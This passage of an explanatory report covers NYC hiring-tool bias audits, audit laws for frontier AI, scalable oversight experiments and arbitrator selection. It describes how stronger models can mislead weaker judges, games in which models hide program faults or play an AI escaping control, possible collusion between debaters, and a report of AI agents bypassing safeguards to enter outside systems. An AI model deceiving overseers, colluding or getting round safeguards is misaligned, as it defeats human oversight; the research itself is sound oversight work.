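Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 applicants from one group, and the group with the highest selection rate had a rate of 50%. The published impact ratio would be 0.90. With another 50 applicants of unknown race, the first group's selection rate could be anywhere from 30% to 63%, and its impact ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27. The lower figures assume that all 50 belonged to the group and were rejected, and the upper figures assume that all 50 belonged to it and were selected.

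By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures measure how many of the published results are too incomplete to rule out discrimination, not how many tools discriminate.

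For tools that score applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, a woman is a third as likely as a man to get an interview, but the audit does not have to report this. Gerchick and colleagues point out that employers commonly set their own cut-offs, so a figure based on the median may not describe any decision that an employer makes.

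In 16% of the reports, the audit used test data instead of data from real applicants. The rule allows this when an employer has too few past results for a statistically significant audit. In some cases the auditor had generated the applicants' scores randomly. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. The rule also allows employers to share an audit that pools their data. The researchers found what seemed to be the same results in reports posted by several large companies, including the airline JetBlue and the drug maker Pfizer. This may be legal, but a job seeker could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer they were applying to.

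One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it had marked a tool as failed. They also noticed employers and auditors overwriting old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

### How the city checked the audits

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites people, on its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, to report an employer that used a tool without the required audit. A job seeker can do so only if they know that the employer used such a tool and that the law covered it. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

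In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the department had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, pretending to have complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls went to the wrong place instead of the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

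The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and, according to DLA Piper, found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real violations and included the one the department found, the department had detected about 6% of them. Timko and Schmidt report that the 17 cases concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

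The choice of companies limited the exercise further. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department therefore checked only employers that had at least tried to comply with the law.

The department's lack of expertise was part of the problem. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, write that it admitted having little technical capability of its own but did not consistently use the help available from the city's technology office when deciding whether the law covered a tool. Sources also disagree about whether the department could investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues understood that it could not, while according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's audit found that it could but rarely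 did.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complain, set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which carried out a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and stands to gain business from stricter enforcement. Law firms such as DLA Piper also sell advice on complying with the law.

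Enforcement may have improved since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that under a new commissioner the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. Cunningham and Witt describe a Connecticut law, in effect from October 2027, that borrows from New York's approach but requires employers only to notify applicants and employees about such tools, not to have them audited.

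### Levels of access to a model

A hiring tool produces the same kind of result for every applicant, so an auditor can compare results across groups. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) may explain a tenancy agreement to one user and write software for the next, which leaves no single set of outcomes to check. What an auditor can learn about such a model depends on which of three kinds of access the auditor has.

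| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and read the outputs, as a customer does | Faults that appear in ordinary use | Rare faults, and what the model could do without its safeguards |
| Deeper model access | Inspect the model's internal values, retrain it, or run it without filters | Abilities and tendencies that safeguards hide | How the company runs the model and what its staff know |
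| Internal records | Read test results, incident reports and logs, and interview staff | Whether the company followed its own procedures, and which faults it knew about | Anything that nobody tested or wrote down |

Auditors who can only send queries need no permission beyond an ordinary account, and they can find many common faults. For example, a tenants' charity could ask a chatbot a thousand questions about eviction and have a lawyer mark the answers. Rare faults are harder to find. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of queries, the chance that *n* random queries all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 queries without a fault, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million queries a day could still give 100,000 faulty answers. The calculation also assumes that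 the auditor's questions resemble those of real users and that the company has not given the auditor's account a more careful version of the model.

Deeper access helps most with testing what a model can do. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but be trained to refuse. An auditor can often find out which by removing the filters or retraining the model slightly. This requires specialist skills and, if the auditor takes a copy of the model away, security good enough to prevent its theft. The auditor may also have less knowledge of the subject being tested than the model has.

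Some facts are only in the company's records. According to the regulatory news service MLex (2026), OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its AI agents had bypassed safeguards during cybersecurity tests and entered outside computer systems. An auditor with a customer's account could not have discovered this by questioning the public model, because it happened during the company's internal testing. The early legal advice against Robodebt's averaging was also only in internal files. Records can also have gaps, as the Dutch city's assessment of its welfare program did.

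### Illinois requires an audit of the company's own plan

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From January 2028, each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety. It must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

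Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Levi and colleagues write that it covers the company's internal controls and its compliance with the act's obligations. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's section on frameworks. The act also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and on the narrower reading an auditor might have no duty to check whether they did.

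On either reading, the company writes the framework that the auditor judges it against. The act lists subjects that the framework must cover, such as the security of unreleased models and the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the company sets those thresholds. A company that promises little will find it easier to comply, and an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework.

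The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Bad legal advice and wrongly refused benefits are excluded, however many people they affect.

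The company must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit is a violation, which gives the audit requirement more force than Local Law 144 has had so far. Redaction could still hide the parts that outsiders most need in order to judge the auditor's work.

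### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither requires a company to undergo an audit. The first, SB 813, creates an official status for "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria. Working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, will advise the agency. An organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses if the fee does not depend on the result. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

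Companies may still have a reason to volunteer for an audit. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer could therefore pay for an audit partly to use it in court. The audit might also help the claimant if it had found the fault and the company had done nothing about it.

The second law, AB 1405, governs auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of a company's compliance with state AI law. Auditors may not review their own work or seek a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. State-licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules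 instead of some of these.

Neither law gives an auditor a right to see anything, so what it may examine will depend on its agreement with the company. AB 1405 requires the auditor to disclose the limits of its work, including anything within the scope of the audit that it did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access it had. This is useful because an auditor that could only send queries to a model would have to say so, and would find it harder to pass off a light check as a thorough one.

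However, AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company but does not require the company to publish it. People who might be misled by an announcement that a system had "passed" may not see the list of gaps. Illinois requires publication, but an audit under Illinois law might not have to include the list, because AB 1405 applies to audits of compliance with "state law", which presumably means California's.

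### Proposals in Congress and elsewhere

A federal law could replace some of these arrangements. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. MLex reports that it would require frontier developers to be more open about their systems and to undergo third-party audits. It would also override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers in these areas, possibly including Illinois's audit requirement. The bill had not advanced by 10 September. The Trump administration promised a voluntary assessment scheme in a June executive order, and critics complained that the administration was keeping the details private.

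| Measure | Status | Does it require audits? | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Yes, annually, for large frontier developers | Audits from January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | No | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | No, but auditors must register | Register due by January 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026; not advanced by 10 September | Yes, if enacted | None until enacted |

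A Virginia law passed in 2026 requires a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license AI auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026).

### The comparison with financial auditors

The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that advised on the Illinois and California bills, says AI auditors will need access to developers' internal systems to do the job that accounting firms do when they check companies' books. It argues that investors can rely on published accounts because an accounting firm stakes its reputation on them. Arthur Andersen, which had approved Enron's accounts, collapsed after the energy company's fraud was exposed.

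Arthur Andersen's reputation suffered because Enron failed in public and investors could see what they had lost. An AI auditor that overlooks a bias in hiring software or a pattern of bad medical advice may never be exposed, since the people affected often cannot tell that anything went wrong. The comparison is stronger for catastrophic risks, where a failure would be obvious, but only after the harm had occurred. The call for internal access is easier to accept, because an auditor who can only question a chatbot cannot verify how the company secures its models or handles incidents.

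Support for the laws extends well beyond campaigners. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, described the two California bills as complementary. MLex reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed both bills and the Illinois act while asking Congress for a national standard. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said federal rules could settle assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. Developers have an interest in how strict those rules are, and firms that sell assessments gain customers from any law that requires assessments.

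BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was acting before the necessary standards existed. New York's experience partly supports this objection. The city gave auditors an exact formula, and they still disagreed about how to apply it. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. Frontier auditors will start with much less guidance. But New York could fix some of its problems without any advance in how to measure bias. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place, and that old audits stay available when new ones appear.

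## Judging a system more capable than the judge

An auditor can have full access to a model and still be unable to tell whether its answers are right. A housing lawyer can check a chatbot's advice on eviction if the lawyer is at least as capable in the subject as the chatbot. If the chatbot is more capable, the lawyer is in much the same position as the tenant, who cannot judge the advice. A report of "no errors found" could then mean that the advice was sound or that the lawyer missed the mistakes.

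Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to help a judge assess a more capable system. In most experiments, AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge. The experimenters already know the answer, so they can count how often the judge is right.

### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate each other, hoping that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), mostly with people standing in for the AI systems.

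The judge received a question about a science fiction story and two possible answers, one of them right. Only the two debaters could read the story. The judge first gave a probability for each answer. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, after which the judge and debaters took turns. A debater could write 750 characters a turn, up to 250 of them quoted from the story. The software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could not pass off invented text as quotation. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and chose whether to continue.

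Each debater's score was log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. The judge's score was

log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge continues twice and finishes 80% sure of the right answer. The judge scores −0.42, the honest debater −0.32 and the dishonest one −2.32. If the judge had been 80% sure of the wrong answer, the judge's score would have been −2.42. Answering "50–50" at the start scores −1. The logarithm makes it best for judges to report what they really believe, and the penalty for continuing stops them from reading the whole story through quotations.

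Debaters therefore gain by convincing the judge, whether or not their answer is true. Only the opponent makes a false claim costly.

In consultancy, a single consultant with no opponent defends an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is correct half the time. The judge questions the consultant and then decides. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training models on people's ratings. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, that training teaches a model to sound right whether or not it is.

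In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, credit the term to Fabien Roger, whose 2024 version also trains the AI to convince the judge. Later experiments have mostly left out this training.

| | Debate | Consultancy | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge sees | Arguments for both answers | Arguments for one answer | Arguments for one answer |
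| Who chooses the AI's answer | The experimenters | The experimenters, who choose the right one half the time | The AI |
| What earns the AI a reward | The judge prefers its answer to the opponent's | The judge believes it | The judge believes it |
| Accuracy of a judge who always agrees with the AI | Does not apply, as the AIs disagree | 50% | The same as the AI's own accuracy |

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's final choice is right. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for, and a capable AI usually chooses the right one, so a judge can get a high score by always agreeing with it.

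### Experiments with a text the judge could not read

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, and collected 413 sessions. Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is too close to tell apart. GPT-4 kept repeating its quotations and argued badly for wrong answers. Judges still chose the right answer in 87% of the consultancies in which GPT-4 defended a wrong one, whereas dishonest human consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

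The judges' mistakes had different causes in consultancy and debate. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had overlooked evidence that would have helped. More skilful experts should make the debate problem rarer and the consultancy problem worse.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this prediction with language models as the experts. They made a model more persuasive by having it write up to 16 versions of each argument and using a second model to pick the most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

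| Experts | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These judges lacked a document. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had the same problem with Robodebt, and an opponent who had read the department's files could have quoted the instructions that officials withheld. But an auditor may read everything and still not understand it, and success when a story is hidden from the judge provides little evidence about that case.

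### Judges who see everything but understand less

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both cases with 128 questions from each of nine sets, which covered reading, mathematics, coding, logic, science and images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models judged, three of them weaker than it.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. This is a weaker test than comparing debate with a judge working alone, because a consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. On reading questions where only the debaters could see the article, judges did better with a debate than alone, though judges who could read the article did better still. On the other tasks, where judge and debaters had the same information, debate improved on the judge working alone only slightly or not at all. Kenton and colleagues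 suggest that the judges may have been poor at following debates because their training had mostly prepared them to answer questions directly.

The results for open consultancy are more worrying. Judges believed the consultant about as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Adding an opponent made judges much better at spotting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

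### How the size of the gap matters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen system pulls ahead. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating *G* and the system trying to get past it has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

Each model had a general rating, from a website where people vote on models' answers, and separate ratings for its skill on each side of four games. The games were debate, the party game Mafia, one in which a model tried to hide a fault in a program, and one in which a model played a company's AI trying to escape. An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher.

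The researchers then estimated the success of a chain, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so a chain of five checks that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds only 59% of the time. With the best number of checks and a gap of 400 points in general rating, they estimated success at 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the hidden faults and 9.4% for the escape game. Success generally fell as the gap grew.

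At a 400-point gap, debate is barely better than guessing. It looks far better than the other games, but a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while a player acting at random almost never wins the others. Stronger models were better judges but no better at winning debates, which is encouraging because it suggests that training judges might help. When the task was to find hidden faults, the attackers gained more from extra ability than the checkers did.

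All four games are simplified. The models deceived because the experimenters told them to, and people would have noticed many of the hidden faults. The debates also relied on the two debaters opposing each other, but advanced systems might cooperate against the judge.

### When a critic helps

A judge who has all the information might still benefit from a critic who notices something the judge would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when this happens. It treats debate as a source of reward labels, the verdicts of "right" or "wrong" that determine what a model learns in training.

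A model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labelled the solution. This setup was compared with open consultancy, in which the model defended its solution without a critic. No model had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong, so this comparison is fairer than the earlier ones.

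A judge who approves everything can still have high accuracy. If 80 of 100 solutions are right, that judge is 80% accurate but catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues instead used macro-F1, which averages one score for right solutions and another for wrong ones. Each score combines how many solutions of that kind the judge identifies with how often the judge is correct when using that label. The judge who approves everything scores 0.89 on the right solutions and 0 on the wrong ones, for an average of 0.44.

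| Arguing model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, within chance |

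In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither was true of the other two pairings, where the critic made the judge less careful. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the solution itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31% of cases and mostly summarised the critic's assessment.

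In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full exchange in 94–99% of cases, so further rounds of argument added little. An overseer could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the later rounds. It would first have to test whether the critic is better than its own staff, using problems with known answers. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

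### Letting the systems settle it themselves

If weak judges are bad at evaluating arguments, the AI systems could try to agree before the judge decides. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 620 expert-level questions that two models had answered differently, one of them correctly. In each of up to five rounds, both models looked for the crux, the premise or step on which they differed, and each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to keep defending its original answer.

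| Who decides | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 19.6% |
| The judge, after debate | 49.2% |
| The judge, after separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| The judge, after the models try to agree | 62.1% |
| The better of the two models alone | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than picking one of the two models' answers at random. Collaboration did much better, but the improvement did not come from the judge's evaluation. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues examined, the judge adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Always using the better model's answer would have been slightly more accurate than collaboration, but a user would need to know which model was better.

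Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly trying to find the answer, but an intermediary usually has to consider that they may not be. Even honest models sometimes talked each other into the wrong answer, which the judge then approved. Stronger judges did better with debate, which gave them a disagreement to examine.

### Judges who expect the AI to be right

Recchia and colleagues argue that the usual experiments leave out confirmation bias, a serious source of error in which people favour information that supports what they already believe. In consultancy experiments, a judge who always defers is right only half the time, so judges learn to be suspicious. Outside the laboratory, judges know that the system is usually right and often see its answer before they assess it, so confirmation bias makes them more likely to accept it. Even well-trained judges may assume that a system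 is competent because somebody is paying them to evaluate it.

A judge whose error rates stay the same can do more harm as the model improves, and this is hard to fix. In an invented example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. The judge corrects 15 of its 25 mistakes but also overrules 15 of its correct answers, so the final score is still 75. Now suppose the model improves to 95 right answers, while the judge still corrects 60% of mistakes and overrules 20% of correct answers. The judge corrects 3 mistakes and creates 19, which lowers the score from 95 to 79. Always deferring to the model would keep the score at 95, but an auditor who always defers cannot do the job of finding faults.

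In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In another study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

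Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The earlier success may have come partly from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy stops helping when the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

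Some evidence suggests that debate can help judges who already hold a view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19, using judges with either mainstream or sceptical opinions. Both groups were more accurate after debate. Among mainstream judges who started and finished with the wrong answer, confidence grew by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate. Debate helped the sceptics less, and their changes of mind followed a similar pattern under both methods.

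### Questions on which experts disagree

Many oversight methods break a hard question into parts that a person can judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that this always works. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may differ. Breaking up a fuzzy task may produce some crisp parts, but others will still be fuzzy.

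Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with the use of AI agents to research whether the next AI system is safe. One part of that question might be how much an experiment on a specially built model reveals about the real one. Existing methods for breaking up the question assume that a person can answer each part clearly and correctly, but specialists could study this experiment closely and still disagree. Legal advice presents the same difficulty. A lawyer can look up the notice period for an eviction, but two good lawyers may disagree about whether a court would find the landlord's conduct reasonable. Breaking up the question still helps if each part is easier than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues regard it as an open question how often that is true.

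Combining the parts is a further problem, because they may share a mistake. Suppose ten tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they all miss the fault when it is wrong, that chance rises to about 10%. A judge could assess each test correctly and still be far too confident if they treated the tests as independent. The same problem arises with ten auditors who use the same method.

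### Small checks with known error rates

Another approach bases the verdict on checks the person can carry out, however persuasive the AI is. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. The person asks for one detail at a time and checks it, rejecting the AI's output if a check fails and accepting it once enough checks have passed.

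Each round has two error bounds. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done properly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does the check properly. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If *a* is the lowest chance that an honest AI supplies what the check needs, then over *n* rounds

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]<sup>*n*</sup>

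chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (*ac*)<sup>*n*</sup>

More rounds of questions make the judge less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. The limit on accepting false claims holds even if the AI lies and adapts its answers to the questions.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an AI claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 grids of numbers. The person checking the claim could redo the whole multiplication or use a quick random test that detects a wrong result at least half the time, so *q* is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues assume people do the test properly slightly more than 99% of the time and set *a* at 0.99. They aim to accept no more than 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones.

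| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five quick tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five quick tests meet both targets. Four would let through too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones. The result depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes in the long calculation. The full multiplication would also meet both targets if its mental load were half as large.

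Checking a small sample works badly when a fault could be in only one of many places. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule satisfies 100 requirements, and an organiser checks requirements at random, doing each check properly 90% of the time. If one requirement fails, each check has only a 0.9% chance of exposing it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organiser would need 332 passed checks to reduce the chance of a faulty schedule passing them all to the 5% target. After 20 checks, that chance could still be 83%. Checking all 100 requirements once would be more sensible.

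The formulas need reliable values for *q* and *c*, and nobody has yet measured how well people perform such checks. In simulations where one model questioned another without these strict rules, the results depended on how hard the questions were. On a very hard exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of a stronger model's wrong answers without revision and only 25% of its right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right.

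### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a claim can be extremely hard to prove but easy to check once proved. A person or an AI can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps before it. The proof's length, author and persuasiveness make no difference. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, *q* is close to 0 and *c* is close to 1, so a judge far weaker than the author can rely on the result.

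Lean can determine whether the proof establishes the formal statement. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, checking a formal object does not show that it faithfully represents the original ordinary-language claim. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what its author meant and that the proof does not rely on an extra assumption. Lean can help with the second check by listing the axioms the proof uses.

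Suppose somebody wants to prove a theorem about odd primes greater than 2 but types "even" instead of "odd". No even primes are greater than 2, so anything the theorem claims about them is true, and the proof checker Lean will accept a correct proof of it even though the result is worthless. Subtler mistakes can occur in the definitions on which a statement depends. Finding them takes someone who knows the subject, but that person has to read only the statement and its definitions, which are often much shorter than the proof.

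Most questions people ask a chatbot have no formal version, but benefit rules are easier to formalize. A state could write its income rule in a formal language and ask for a proof that its software applies the rule correctly to every possible applicant. A lawyer would still need to confirm that the formal rule matches the law. Robodebt's software averaged people's income as the department intended, so it could have passed the proof check while still producing unlawful debts.

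## Who chooses and who pays the intermediary

An intermediary that finds a fault still has to report it honestly, which is harder if the company it examines also chooses and pays it. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from outside AI, from arbitrators who settle disputes between US stockbrokers and their customers and auditors who measure factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

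### Striking names from a list

An arbitrator is a private judge whose decision binds both sides. Almost everyone who opens a US brokerage account agrees to take any dispute to arbitration instead of court. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied roughly 5,000 such disputes between 1998 and 2019. Customers accused their financial advisers of misconduct such as fraud or trading excessively to earn commission. The median customer claimed $240,000, and arbitrators awarded an average of 53% of the amount claimed.

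The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, has a roster of more than 7,000 arbitrators. For each place on a panel, a computer draws a list of names at random. Under rules introduced in 2007, the list had ten names, and the customer and the firm could each strike up to four. Each side then ranked the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking got the case.

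The choice of arbitrator makes a large difference to the award. Egan and colleagues compared arbitrators working in the same place at the same time, controlling for the allegations, the products and the adviser's record. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on a claim of $240,000.

If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, the customer would strike those who favoured firms from the list, the firm would strike those who favoured customers, and favouring either side would not help an arbitrator get work. In the 536 cases for which Egan and colleagues had the complete lists shown to the parties, arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average awards.

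The comparison is between arbitrators on the same list for the same case, so differences between cases, such as industry-friendly arbitrators getting weaker claims, cannot explain the result. Until 2007, each side could strike as many names as it liked. When FINRA limited strikes that year, the firms' advantage fell by more than half, as one would expect if it came from knowing whom to strike.

Brokerage firms reportedly keep private "strike lists" of arbitrators to avoid. Customers receive a report on each arbitrator that lists past cases. In principle they could work out the arbitrator's leanings from it, but they would have to repeat much of the study's statistical analysis. Customers who hired lawyers specialising in these disputes had arbitrators who typically gave awards about 8 percentage points higher than the arbitrators of customers who represented themselves. The lawyers may not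 explain the whole difference, since customers who find a specialist may differ in other ways.

The firm gains when only it knows how the arbitrators are likely to rule. Suppose a list has three arbitrators, who would award the customer 20%, 40% and 60% of the claim, and each side strikes one name. If both sides know these figures, the customer strikes the 20% arbitrator, the firm strikes the 60% arbitrator, and the 40% arbitrator hears the case. If only the firm knows them, it still strikes the 60% arbitrator, but the customer strikes one of the other two at random. The award is then equally likely to be 20% or 40%, so the expected award falls by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, even though nobody has broken a rule and every arbitrator decides honestly.

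### How competition for work tilts the whole pool

In this example, the 60% arbitrator never gets a case as long as the firm knows her record, and she goes unpaid because FINRA pays arbitrators only for the cases they hear. If she cut her award to 39%, the firm would strike the 40% arbitrator instead, who would then have a reason to go lower too. Arbitrators who cared only about fees would keep undercutting one another until they all gave the lowest possible award, even if none of them initially favoured the industry.

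Most arbitrators presumably also care about being fair. Egan and colleagues built a model in which an arbitrator who considers *b* the fair award, but gives *a*, can expect a benefit of

chance of selection × (fee − *θ* × |*a* − *b*|)

The term *θ* measures, in dollars, how reluctant an arbitrator is to depart from the award they think is fair. Egan and colleagues set it at $10,000, a value at which their model reproduces the rise in awards after the 2007 rule change. At that value, an arbitrator would reduce a fair award by one percentage point for an extra $100. The fee for a typical case was about $1,200.

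Suppose competition leads each of the three arbitrators to cut their award by five percentage points, to 15%, 35% and 55%. The customer's expected award is then as follows.

| | Customer does not know the arbitrators | Customer knows them as well as the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators award what they think is fair | 30% | 40% |
| Arbitrators compete for work | 25% | 35% |

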